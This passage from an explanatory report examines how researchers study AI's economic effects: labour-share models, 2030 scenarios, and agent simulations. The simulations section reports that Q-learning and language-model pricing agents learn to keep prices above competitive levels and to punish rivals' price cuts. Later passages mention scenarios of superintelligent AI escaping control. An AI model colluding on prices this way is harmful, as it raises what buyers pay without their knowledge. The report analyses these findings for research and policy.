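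A simple example is an invented economy with two tasks and 100 workers. Output is the square root of the product of the amounts done of each task. One unit of compute can replace one worker on the first task, but only people can do the second. With 10,000 units of compute, computers do all of the first task and people do all of the second, so output is √(10,000 × 100), or 1,000. One more worker would add about 5 units of output, so the wage is 5 units and the labour share is 50 per cent.

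Now suppose a new AI system can do the second task, using four units of compute to replace each worker. The 100 workers can do the work of 400 units of compute, so the economy has the equivalent of 10,400 units. Output is highest when each task gets half. That gives 5,200 units of the first task and 1,300 of the second (5,200 / 4), for an output of 2,600.

When the amount of compute Q is large, output in this second economy is Q/4 + L, where L is the number of workers. More compute no longer raises a worker's pay, because compute and labour now add together instead of multiplying each other as they did before. One more worker saves four units of compute, which are worth one unit of output, so the wage is 1. Output has risen by 160 per cent, but the wage has fallen by 80 per cent and the labour share has fallen from 50 to about 4 per cent.

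Restrepo proves the same result for any production function that meets his assumptions. Once computers can do all bottleneck work, no employer pays more for a person than the cost of the compute that would replace them. People in supplementary work earn even less, because otherwise someone would automate their jobs.

### The bound on the labour share

This cap on wages means that the labour share cannot exceed H / (Q + H), where H is the compute needed to replace everyone's work and Q is the compute the economy has.

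Restrepo uses estimates of the human brain's computing power, between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, to give a sense of scale. If everyone on Earth worked, 8 billion people at 10¹⁷ each would come to 8 × 10²⁶. The bound then depends on total compute as follows:

| Total compute (operations per second) | Bound at 10¹⁶ per person | Bound at 10¹⁷ per person | Bound at 10¹⁸ per person |
|---|---|---|---|
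| 10²¹ | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 10²⁷ | 7% | 44% | 89% |
| 10³⁰ | 0.008% | 0.08% | 0.8% |

With compute at 10²¹, the bound rules out almost nothing, so this argument would not show that the labour share must be low even if AGI arrived tomorrow. Restrepo gives no dates, but compute has grown about tenfold every six years since 2007. At that pace, compute would reach 10²⁷ around 2060 and 10³⁰ around 2080.

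The brain is only a stand-in, since AI may need more or less compute than a brain for the same work. If better algorithms reduced the requirement to 10¹⁵ per person, the bound at 10²⁷ would be 0.8 per cent instead of 44 per cent. The timing is therefore very uncertain, but the bound approaches zero as compute grows, for any finite requirement.

### Why wages can rise while the labour share falls

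A falling labour share means only that total pay grows more slowly than output. Restrepo proves that total pay ends up at least as high as it was before any automation. If total pay were lower, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce as they did before and earn more. In a competitive economy, workers would already have taken any such opportunity.

The theorem compares the wage under full automation with the wage before any automation. Without computers, the 100 workers in the example would split equally between the two tasks and produce 50 units, for a wage of 0.5 each. Full automation doubles that wage to 1, as the theorem requires. But the wage was 5 just before AI learned the second task, and the theorem does not rule out the fall from 5 to 1.

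In *Discussion*, their published response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that it is unclear whether workers would gain from moving from today's partly automated economy to full automation. All three are at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Lashkari also works at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

Restrepo does examine the transition. If AI can do the second task from the start but compute is scarce, people keep doing that task until the economy has 400 units of compute. Their wage rises smoothly from 0.5 to 1 and stays there. If compute is plentiful and the algorithm arrives late, the wage climbs well above 1 and then crashes. The workers with the most to lose are therefore those who earn high wages because they do the last task machines can't do.

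The theorem also assumes that compute and labour are the only scarce resources. If production needs land or energy too, people in the zone without AI would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of such resources, and that even if it didn't, wages and rents together would still rise, though workers who own no land might not share in that gain.

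In an extension of the model, AI also does scientific research, and wages can grow indefinitely. New knowledge raises the output of people and computers alike. Suppose compute grows by 30 per cent a year, and technology grows a third as fast because discoveries get harder to make. Once compute produces nearly all output, wages grow by about 10 per cent a year and output by about 40 per cent. After ten years of continuous growth at these rates, wages have nearly tripled, output has grown 55-fold and the labour share has fallen to a twentieth of its earlier level.

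### Three scenarios for 2030

Restrepo's model describes a distant limit. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use a similar approach for the years up to 2030. They wrote the paper for the Anthropic Institute, and Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though anyone can check the equations.

Korinek and Jones's team treat the economy as a large set of tasks, each consisting of many separate jobs to be done, such as reviewing one contract. Either a person or capital (machines, software and compute) does each job, whichever is cheaper. AI affects only cognitive occupations, which cover management, professional, sales and office work and employ 62 per cent of US workers. Five inputs describe how far AI has spread by 2030 and how it changes the work:

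| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Assumptions for 2030* | | | |
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of the work on those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Fall in cost where AI does or assists the work | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
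| *Results for 2030* | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment rate (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

All the scenarios share an important assumption, that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. If one task becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to another, the economy uses only about 5 per cent more of it relative to the other. The share of spending on the cheaper task therefore falls, and the share on tasks that AI has not made cheaper rises, which protects workers to some extent.

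In the extreme scenario, AI takes over 27 per cent of human work, measured by pay (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9). If that pay all went to the owners of capital, the labour share would fall from 60 to about 44 per cent. But automation makes the work cheaper, so it takes a smaller part of total spending, which raises that figure to 49 per cent. Demand for capital then exceeds supply, so its owners can charge more, and the labour share ends at 45 per cent.

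Workers receive 45 per cent of a GDP that is about a third higher, so their total earnings are almost exactly what they would have been without AI. The average wage rises by 9.7 per cent only because it excludes people without a job. People employed in cognitive occupations earn 11.5 per cent less than they would have without AI, and nearly 18 per cent of cognitive workers are unemployed. Workers in other occupations earn about 34 per cent more, because those occupations need workers and few people can switch into them quickly.

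Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, and Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that Anthropic isn't saying which is more likely. The middle scenario is therefore not a forecast, and having three scenarios doesn't give each a one-in-three chance. The paper also includes a survey of 10,980 US adults. When their answers are run through the model, the median result is close to the substantial scenario, but this is evidence only of what the public expects.

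In the model, AI affects 14 per cent of tasks in mid-2026 and does or assists 10 per cent of the work on them, which comes to 1.4 per cent of all work. By the start of 2030, that share has to reach 30 per cent in the extreme scenario, doubling about every nine or ten months, but only 4 per cent in the modest one. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that Anthropic's economists think the next year or two could reveal which path the economy is on, though other economic shocks could obscure the early signs. Because GDP barely differs between the scenarios before 2028, the spread of AI use should be an earlier clue than growth.

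### Changing the uncertain inputs

One of the least certain inputs is how readily investors supply more capital when its return rises. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in the price of renting capital. They admit that this is higher than historical saving rates would suggest over five years, but argue that data centres attract money from all over the world and take only a year or two to build. They also ran the extreme scenario with other values:

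| Growth in capital per 1% rise in its rental price | GDP compared with no AI | Average wage compared with no AI | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +21.3% | −9.2% | 41.2% |
| 3% | +32.4% | +9.7% | 45.2% |
| 6% | +37.2% | +18.3% | 46.9% |
| Unlimited at the current price | +43.3% | +30.1% | 49.1% |

The labour share falls by at least 10 percentage points in every row, but the average wage may rise or fall. Readers who accept the extreme assumptions about AI can therefore be fairly confident that the labour share would drop, but much less confident that workers would earn more.

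How fast cognitive wages adjust matters just as much to the people affected. If pay adjusts at once, cognitive wages end up 42 per cent lower than they would be without AI, but only 2.6 per cent of cognitive workers are unemployed. If pay adjusts very slowly, those who keep their jobs earn 2.8 per cent more than they would without AI, but 24 per cent of cognitive workers are unemployed. Looking only at wages or only at unemployment would therefore give opposite answers about which case is better.

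Some omissions are harder to test because no number in the model represents them. The model leaves out robots that can do physical work and the slump in spending when people lose their jobs. It also gives all workers in a group the same wage, though simulations can handle more variety. Korinek and colleagues also leave out political economy, or how economic interests and government shape each other. No one in the model strikes, lobbies for lower taxes or votes to ban AI in some occupation. Any of these could change the results by 2030, especially with about one in six cognitive workers out of a job.

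### Objections to a vanishing labour share

The fall to 45 per cent in the extreme scenario is a much weaker claim than Restrepo's fall to zero. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) uses this distinction to argue against Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), which predicts that full automation will produce ever-increasing inequality. According to the newsletter, capital's share could rise to 60 or 70 per cent and stay there. It would approach 100 per cent only if machines were perfect substitutes for people in everything or capital grew without limit.

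In Restrepo's model, the labour share can stay high even when machines can replace people perfectly. It is still 50 per cent in the two-task economy with 400 units of compute. A very low labour share depends mostly on the premise that compute keeps growing.

The stock of compute may not keep growing. Economic Forces points out that investors buy equipment only if it earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. Fast progress makes this harder, because new chips make old ones obsolete. In the two-task economy after full automation, each unit of compute adds a quarter of a unit of output a year. Suppose each unit of compute costs one unit of output to build. If it loses 15 per cent of its value each year, investors earn 10 per cent and keep building, but if it loses 30 per cent, they lose money and the stock of compute stops growing.

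Thompson and colleagues have a related worry about slowing progress in hardware. Annual improvement in the performance of standard microprocessors fell from 52 per cent in 1994–2003 to 4 per cent in 2015–2018, though the parallel chips used for AI kept improving for longer. They also cite a computer vision study that found people would remain cheaper than machines at many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. If compute stopped growing at 10²⁷, the labour share could in principle stay as high as 44 per cent. Better algorithms would lower that figure, but Thompson and colleagues note that algorithms also have theoretical limits.

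Thompson and colleagues also object to Restrepo's assumption of constant returns. A shortage of rare earth minerals could hold back growth even if AI did all the work. People also change what they buy as they get richer, and they tire of having more of the same, neither of which fits Restrepo's production function. In discussing the definition of AGI, Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute could replace an athlete, because human struggle is part of what spectators pay for. But they add that unlimited growth requires automating only enough tasks to keep output growing, so a world with human athletes could still resemble the one Restrepo models.

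The labour share then depends on how much of their income people spend on athletes, musicians and others whose work is valuable because a human does it. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by Philip Trammell, shows that the share could rise to 100 per cent. Suppose people's satisfaction is 10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ), where K is the quantity of goods made by machines and L the quantity made by people. This does not assume a strong taste for human work, since machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human-made goods only 1.

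If each good's price matches the satisfaction from one more unit of it, and L stays at 1, labour receives 9 per cent of spending when K is 1, 52 per cent when K is 5 and 99 per cent when K is 10. By then people have nearly all the machine-made goods they could want, so an extra one is worth almost nothing. The price of these goods falls faster than their quantity rises, so spending moves to concerts and football matches.

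Trammell makes the best case for a high labour share, then argues that the share will probably fall anyway. Natural beaches and mineral deposits will stay scarce too, so people may spend money on them that would otherwise go to human performers. In contests such as lawsuits and wars, each side wants more machines than the other, however many both have. Human-made goods also take time to enjoy. Someone with a free evening and far better machine-made entertainment might not go to a human concert even if the ticket cost nothing.

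Trammell's most persuasive argument is that people keep inventing new things to want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend nearly all their income on songs. A thousand years later, they spend it on cars and phones. Coca-Cola's original drink made up over half of US soda sales in 1940 and makes up less than a fifth now, because rivals kept inventing other drinks. If AI does the inventing, new machine-made goods might appear even faster. But new goods have so far replaced human labour less than they have replaced any single product. Trammell also concedes that his arguments vary in rigour.

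The economist Garett Jones considers the opposite case, in which capital's share of income falls to zero. His thought experiment, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026), has two versions. In one, production always requires both people and machines, so machines become cheap as they multiply. In the other, AI replicates people perfectly and capital becomes so plentiful that, like air, it has no price. Marginal Revolution stresses that this is not a prediction. The thought experiment does show that assuming AI will be very capable is not enough to determine who gets the income.

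The arguments for a large fall in the labour share are stronger than those for a fall to zero. A large fall requires only that machines become good substitutes for most work and that people keep finding uses for those machines. A fall to zero also requires compute to grow without limit and human-made goods to take an ever smaller share of spending, for as long as the economy exists.

### From labour share to influence

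Researchers can use Restrepo's proof to identify which of his premises to test, though the proof is not evidence that they are true. If compute grew to many times what people's work is worth and the labour share stayed high, at least one premise would have to be wrong.

The essay *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* argues that the mathematics in economic papers on advanced AI is usually right and that the problem is their assumptions. Most models assume secure property rights, for example, although these depend on a state that is able and willing to enforce them. They also assume that people form their own wants, but advanced AI might shape these as easily as parents shape a small child's. And they treat AI only as property, although it might own property itself.

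The essay also calculates that if an analysis takes the more likely side of ten such questions, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right, it will get all ten right only 0.6 per cent of the time. This is a good warning against treating a model as a forecast, but it exaggerates the problem. The questions may not be independent, and some wrong answers would strengthen the conclusion or cancel one another out.

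Even a correct forecast of the labour share does not show who receives the rest of national income. For example, an economy might have 100 households with equal wages and a labour share that falls from 60 to 45 per cent. If ten households own all the capital, the other ninety see their share of national income fall from 54 to 40.5 per cent. If all 100 own equal amounts of capital, those ninety receive 90 per cent both before and after.

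Taxes and benefits can have a similar effect. Korinek and colleagues calculate that in their extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9 per cent of GDP would keep cognitive workers' total income where it would have been without AI and still leave the rest of the economy more than 20 per cent better off. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) examines four scenarios for the US federal budget, also without giving probabilities. In two of them, AI raises productivity by the same amount and nobody loses a job. These two differ because of an assumption about who receives the gains, which go to everyone in proportion to income in one scenario and only to the richest fifth in the other.

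People can also have an income without having influence, since a state that pays everyone's income can withdraw it. The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues, as Kulveit and colleagues do, that AI which replaces labour reduces society's incentives to care about people, and adds that it entrenches those who already have power. Thompson and colleagues likewise warn that the owners of AI could gain overwhelming political power, and that workers might then no longer be paid what they add to output, although Restrepo assumes they are. Both claims are plausible, but neither follows from his equations, which contain no government.

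The labour share could also stay high while most people lose influence. Forethought describes a future in which a few star entertainers earn most of the wages. The labour share would look healthy, but nearly everyone else would earn a tiny fraction of national income.

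## Using simulations

When the feedback among firms or workers is too complex to solve with equations, researchers can simulate it one step at a time. The programmer creates a population of agents, decides what each can observe and do, and writes rules for how they choose. In every round, the computer applies the rules to each agent, updates the agents' situations and records overall results such as the average price. Most simulations include some randomness, so researchers run them many times and report how much the results vary.

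A classic example is the segregation model that the economist Thomas Schelling published in 1971. It puts two kinds of agent on a grid, and each agent moves if too few of its neighbours are of its own kind. The two groups can end up almost completely separated even when every agent would be content in a mixed area. *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) notes that Schelling used no data from real people or cities. The model therefore shows that mild preferences can divide a city, without showing that they did so in any real one.

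One simulation run is enough to prove that an outcome can arise under a given set of rules. Showing that it will arise in practice also requires evidence that real firms or people follow similar rules, that the right conditions are common, and that nobody steps in to stop it. Pricing software illustrates the difference because economists first found a harm in simulations and then looked for it in a real market. The harm is system-level because, if competing sellers' software keeps prices high, all buyers in the market pay more, even without any agreement between sellers.

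### How simulated sellers learned to keep prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates sellers that use Q-learning, a simple method for learning by trial and error. In the main version, two firms sell similar products and each chooses among 15 prices. Each firm's program keeps a table that estimates the total profit, now and later, from charging each price in each situation. A situation is the pair of prices the two firms charged last time, so there are 225 situations and 3,375 estimates in each table.

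After each sale period, the program corrects one number in the table:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

Here α is the learning rate, the weight given to new experience, and δ is the weight given to future profit. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and the program's estimate for undercutting its rival is 100. It undercuts, earns 12 and ends up in a situation where its best price is worth 80. The new estimate is 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × (12 + 0.95 × 80), or 98.2. The estimate falls even if 12 is an unusually good profit, because the rival's response has reduced the profit the program can expect later. After many such corrections, the program may stop undercutting.

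The programs chose prices at random at first, then did so less and less often. In the main experiment, they still chose at random about 14 per cent of the time after 500,000 periods. They couldn't communicate, had no instructions to cooperate and knew nothing about the market at the start. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and normally ended a session once both programs' preferred prices in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 periods.

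The outcome measure was the profit gain, which is 0 per cent if the firms earn what they would under ordinary competition and 100 per cent if they earn as much as a monopoly. The average gain in the main experiment was 85 per cent. If each firm would make a profit of 20 under competition and 30 under monopoly pricing, a gain of 85 per cent means a profit of 28.5. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and amount of random exploration, the average gain ranged from 70 to 90 per cent.

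High prices alone don't prove collusion, since a program that has learned badly may also charge too much. To distinguish the two, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program then cut its price too, and in most cases both returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. After a small cut, both programs then charged even less than the forced price. This further drop is consistent with punishment, but not with a simple drift back to the earlier prices.

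Two further checks support this reading. When Calvano and colleagues reduced δ to 0.35, so that future profits hardly counted, the gain fell to 16 per cent. Up to 12 percentage points of that could come from rounding, because the programs could choose from only 15 prices, none of them exactly the competitive price. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish rivals, also priced almost competitively.

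The gain fell to 64 per cent with three firms and 56 per cent with four. Slow learning is a bigger obstacle to applying the result. At mid-range settings, learning took 850,000 periods on average, or about eight years if prices change every five minutes. Prices began to rise long before that, however. Firms can also train software before using it, but training helped only partly. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the gain dropped from 85 to about 20 per cent, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

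Calvano and colleagues concluded cautiously that algorithmic collusion is "more than a remote theoretical possibility". Later work supports that caution. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven other standard learning programs in a market with identical products. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings had settled near the competitive price. Calvano and colleagues had found a gain above 77 per cent with identical products, so the learning method probably explains much of the difference. Whether such software raises prices in practice therefore depends on which methods firms use, and firms seldom disclose them.

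### Margins at German petrol stations

Germany has required petrol stations to report price changes since 2013, and pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used the price records for the first field study of what happens when such software spreads through a market.

No public list showed which stations had the software, so the researchers inferred it from the stations' behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the study's four authors, explain the method in a separate article. The researchers looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price in a day, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how strongly its prices responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks of each other.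 About 20 per cent of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017, when the software was reaching the market.

Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a good manager might both buy the software and earn higher margins. The study therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a stand-in for a decision at the brand's headquarters. If a brand subsidises the software, its stations are more likely to adopt it for reasons unrelated to any one manager. This method works only if the brand did not change something else that affects margins at the same time.

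Adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent on average, but only at stations with competitors nearby. This comparison is the most informative part of the study, because if the software merely predicted demand better, stations with no local rival should have gained too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only when every station adopted, and were then almost 40 per cent higher than in markets where none did. If one station in five adopts and each decides independently, both stations will have the software in only 4 per cent of two-station markets. The real figure may be quite different because adoption clusters by brand. Still, a large effect in markets where every station adopts need not mean a large effect on the country's petrol prices.

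Some of the estimates changed as the research developed. The 2021 draft of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* used three signs of adoption instead of four, classified about 30 per cent of stations as adopters and put the average rise in margins at 9 per cent. A survey, *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), gives a rise of 28 per cent for two-station markets where both stations adopted. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, and anyone who cites the study should check which version a figure comes from.

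The draft also found that margins started to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted. Stations in these markets became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut immediately with their own, but no more likely to follow a price increase. These findings fit the simulations, in which learning is slow and undercutting is unprofitable because the rival cuts its price too.

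The study confirmed that margins rose when competing stations automated, and it gave good reason to think weaker competition was the cause. It could not show how the software produced this effect. The programs may have learned by trial and error to match price cuts, as in the simulations, or a developer may have written a matching rule into them. Stations may also have used the same supplier, whose software could use data from all its customers to coordinate their prices. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. Clark and Ershov stress that researchers could not see which software each station used, and they recommend that competition authorities take a census of it.

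Quick matching of price cuts is about as probable under a written rule as under learned collusion, so it hardly helps to distinguish them. The year-long delay somewhat favours learned collusion. The distinction matters for policy because a regulator can ban a written rule or data sharing more easily than it can stop separate programs from learning to collude.

### Sellers that run on language models

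Newer simulations replace Q-learning with large language models, which receive a description of the market and past prices and output a price. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that these sellers also reach prices above the competitive level. They do so quickly, which removes much of the earlier objection about speed.

The sellers in that study were nearly identical. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used the openly available model DeepSeek-R1 to simulate sellers that differed. They made a seller patient or short-sighted by telling it the period over which to maximise profit.

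| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two sellers with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| One patient language model, one Q-learning program that is still learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller language model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
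| Five patient sellers | 3% |

Real competitors usually differ in several of these ways at once, so results from identical sellers probably overstate the risk of collusion. But differences between sellers don't always prevent it. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one barely reduced collusion, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

Small choices about how a firm connects a language model to its prices may matter as much as the model itself. In experiments by Bichler and colleagues, models that saw the full price history, including the rival's prices, and posted one price each period could keep prices high. Models that saw only summaries and updated a set of price probabilities every 25 periods moved towards competition when they faced copies of themselves. An auditor who examined only the model and its instructions could miss the effect of these choices.

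There is much less evidence from real markets. In January 2026 Keppo and colleagues wrote that firms had started using language models for pricing too recently for large-scale public data to exist, although Delta Air Lines had announced that generative AI sets some of its domestic fares. The US Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software landlords use to set rents, concerned information sharing between competitors. Keppo's team regard their result on unequal data as support for the theory behind the case, but the result doesn't show what happened to rents.

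The simulations also assume that firms delegate pricing to an algorithm and keep doing so. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants could choose whether to use a pricing program. They used it less as they gained experience, and there was only limited evidence that having the option raised prices. The paper suggests treating this result as a lower bound on the risk, since firms that expect the software to raise profits would use it more. Even so, whether a simulated harm occurs in practice depends partly on whether people adopt the system.

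### Simulated workers

Researchers also use language models to stand in for people in simulations. In older simulations, programmers had to write rules such as "retrain if your wage falls by 10 per cent". Now they can describe a worker's age, job and pay to a language model and ask what that worker would do. These simulated workers can respond to circumstances that no rule covers, but they may not respond as real people would.

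Hu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?*, simulated 1,000 workers using Chinese statistics. Each simulated year, a language model chose whether an employed worker would learn new skills, change occupation, stay put or leave work. Fixed rules then set the worker's pay. Learning AI skills raised a worker's wage by 21 per cent, while trying and failing lowered it by 5 per cent. Some workers who stayed in jobs highly exposed to AI took a 25 per cent pay cut.

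At the start, the best-paid tenth of workers earned on average 5.27 times as much as the worst-paid tenth. Over 30 runs, the ratio after five years averaged 7.31 with AI and 6.40 without it, so more than half of the widening would have happened without AI. When workers chose at random instead of through a language model, AI made no clear difference (5.68 with it and 5.77 without).

The choice of language model changed the result more than AI did. In single runs with AI, the final ratio was 7.66 with GLM-4-Flash, the main model, and 9.82 with DeepSeek-V4. This difference of 2.16 is more than twice the estimated effect of AI (0.91). All four models that Hu and colleagues tried produced a widening gap, but the models may all misrepresent how workers behave in the same way. The study reasonably describes its results as evidence about a mechanism rather than a validated forecast.

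Simulating more agents reduces random error but does not correct bias in the language model. Chopra and colleagues (2025) simulated 8.4 million agents. If half of all agents retrain, the random error in that share is about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 agents and 0.02 points with 8.4 million. But if the language model overstates people's willingness to retrain by 10 points, the simulated share will be 10 points too high with either number of agents.

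### Validation at three levels

Validation means checking a simulation against the world it is supposed to represent. The inputs are the easiest part to check. Hu and colleagues compared their starting population with official figures and found that shares, such as the share of people in each age group, were within 5 percentage points and wages were within 5 per cent. This makes the starting point credible, but it does not test whether the workers' later choices are realistic.

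Researchers can validate individual behaviour by giving the agents a situation that real people have faced and comparing their choices. For example, surveys taken after a large factory closes may record how many workers retrained, moved away or retired. The simulated workers should make these choices in similar proportions, and older and younger workers should differ in the same direction as in the surveys. If the agents use a language model, the event should be more recent than the model's training data, because otherwise the model may be reproducing accounts of the outcome from that data.

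The aggregate pattern is the simulation's result for the whole market or society. In Hu's simulation, the number of people employed in jobs highly exposed to AI fell from 180 to 1 in five years. Labour statistics could show whether real workers are leaving such jobs nearly that fast. This comparison tests the simulation only if the programmer did not use the same statistics to set its rules.

A simulation can match the aggregate pattern for the wrong reason, so individual behaviour and inputs matter too. In the petrol study, the aggregate pattern (higher margins) and part of the individual behaviour (matching price cuts) agreed with Calvano's simulation, but the most important input, the method the software used, remained unknown.

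### Why a good fit to the past is not enough

Suppose two simulations of the labour market both fit twenty years of data, in which machines displaced 1 per cent of workers a year and 90 per cent of these found new jobs within the year. In the first simulation, 90 per cent of displaced workers always find jobs within the year. In the second, the same is true only until new hiring reaches 2 per cent of the workforce, when vacancies run out. If AI displaces 10 per cent of workers in one year, the first simulation leaves 1 per cent of the workforce without a job and the second leaves 8 per cent. The past data are no evidence for one over the other, because hiring never came near 2 per cent of the workforce.

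More data from the same period would not help forecasters. A related problem, which economists call the Lucas critique, is that people adapt when policies or conditions change, so patterns that held under the old conditions may break down. *Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem* (Lee, 2026) adds that AI's abilities and the ways organisations use them also keep changing.

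This is a serious problem for simulations of gradual disempowerment, which concern a state that no longer needs most people's work. Comparing simulations with the past can rule out some bad ones, but it can't establish that the remaining ones are right about such a state. Researchers can test a simulation on a past upheaval that they didn't use to set its rules, and they can report which conclusions hold under several sets of rules that fit the past equally well. In the labour example, both simulations predict some unemployment, but a careful author would report the range of 1 to 8 per cent and say that it depends on a hiring limit nobody has observed.

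### Signs of a weak simulation

Sometimes a simulation produces a result because the programmer wrote it into the rules. In *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, Di Santi and Florida (2026) simulated people working with AI. No version of their basic model let a person and an AI together outperform the better of the two alone. Such gains became possible only after they added a term that lets human skill contribute to the joint result. They are open about this, and the exercise helps clarify what teamwork would require, but it is not evidence that real teams meet that requirement.

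Hu's rule for skills raises a similar concern. A worker who succeeds every year for five years ends up with 2.6 times the original wage (1.21⁵), no matter how many others have learned the same skills. The simulation has no employers, so having more trained workers cannot lower the wage premium. Readers can often find such missing effects by asking what would happen to the result if every agent made the same choice.

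Another warning sign is a result that depends on one uncertain number. Researchers can address this by varying the number and publishing the results. Hu and colleagues did this for the skills premium and found that the wage gap still widened when the premium was zero, though by less. Calvano's study was more thorough, with 10,000 combinations of settings, but it varied only two numbers within one learning method. The later results with other methods show how much such a test can leave out.

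The most common weakness in simulations of social harm may be that the agents cannot resist or adapt. Hu's simulation has an option called "Resist", but it only means staying in the same job, possibly for less pay. Workers cannot join a union, vote for a tax on AI or start a firm. In the pricing simulations, customers cannot complain to a regulator, and the sellers' owners cannot switch the software off. Written scenarios often leave out such responses too.

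If the agents in a simulation cannot oppose a change, their loss of influence is largely built into the model. A better test would let them strike, vote and take work back from AI, with the difficulty of each action based on real cases and then varied. A loss of influence that still occurred when resistance was easy would be much stronger evidence than one that occurred only when resistance was impossible.

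## Using narrative scenarios

A narrative scenario can include events that are hard to express as equations or as rules for simulated agents, such as a court ruling, a bank run or a change of government. It can also show how known facts might combine, which helps researchers decide what to look for. But writing a scenario produces no new facts about the world, so it can't show that a harm is happening.

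### What a scenario is for

Narrative scenarios can help find pathways to harm that specialists have overlooked. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* recommends mapping each risk step by step, from its source to the final harm, so that developers and regulators can look for a way to intervene at every stage. It adds that people often neglect second-order effects, such as the political instability that might follow mass unemployment. A labour economist may study only the unemployment, but someone writing a scenario also has to decide what millions of unemployed people do next.

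Scenarios also expose assumptions. Suppose a writer describes a city that hands its benefit decisions to AI and can't take them back. The writer has to explain why the city doesn't rehire its old staff. If the story works only because nobody in it thinks of rehiring them, the writer has assumed the loss of control without explaining it.

A good explanation often suggests an early sign of trouble. If the explanation is that the old staff have left, a real city could count how many employees can still decide a case without AI. That number should fall well before the city tries to reverse course and fails.

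An exploratory scenario describes something that could happen, which is enough for all these purposes. A forecast also states how likely the events are, or at least which outcome is most likely, so that others can later score it. People often confuse the two because precise dates and figures make an exploratory story look like a prediction.

*AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2025) is a detailed story about the rapid arrival of superhuman AI, and parts of it are meant as a forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, calls it a modal forecast, meaning it describes the most likely outcome rather than the median one. Suppose a forecaster gives superhuman AI a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and 10 per cent in each of the next few years. The most likely year is 2027, but superhuman AI has an 80 per cent chance of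 arriving later or never, and its arrival doesn't become more likely than not until 2030.

### Kasirzadeh's perfect storm

Most stories about AI destroying civilisation have a single decisive cause, usually a superintelligent system that escapes control. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) instead proposes an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to climate change, where each emission does little by itself. Kulveit and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment, which requires no such trigger because institutions could keep running smoothly while people lose their influence over them.

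Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with the "perfect storm MISTER", a thought experiment set in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. These problems grow at the same time, and then a cyberattack sets off the collapse.

| Step | What happens in the scenario | Present evidence cited | Evidence or conjecture? |
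|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Deepfakes and personalised propaganda make rational public debate nearly impossible | Research on deepfakes and on recommendation systems that could manipulate users | The techniques exist; their effect on public debate is conjecture |
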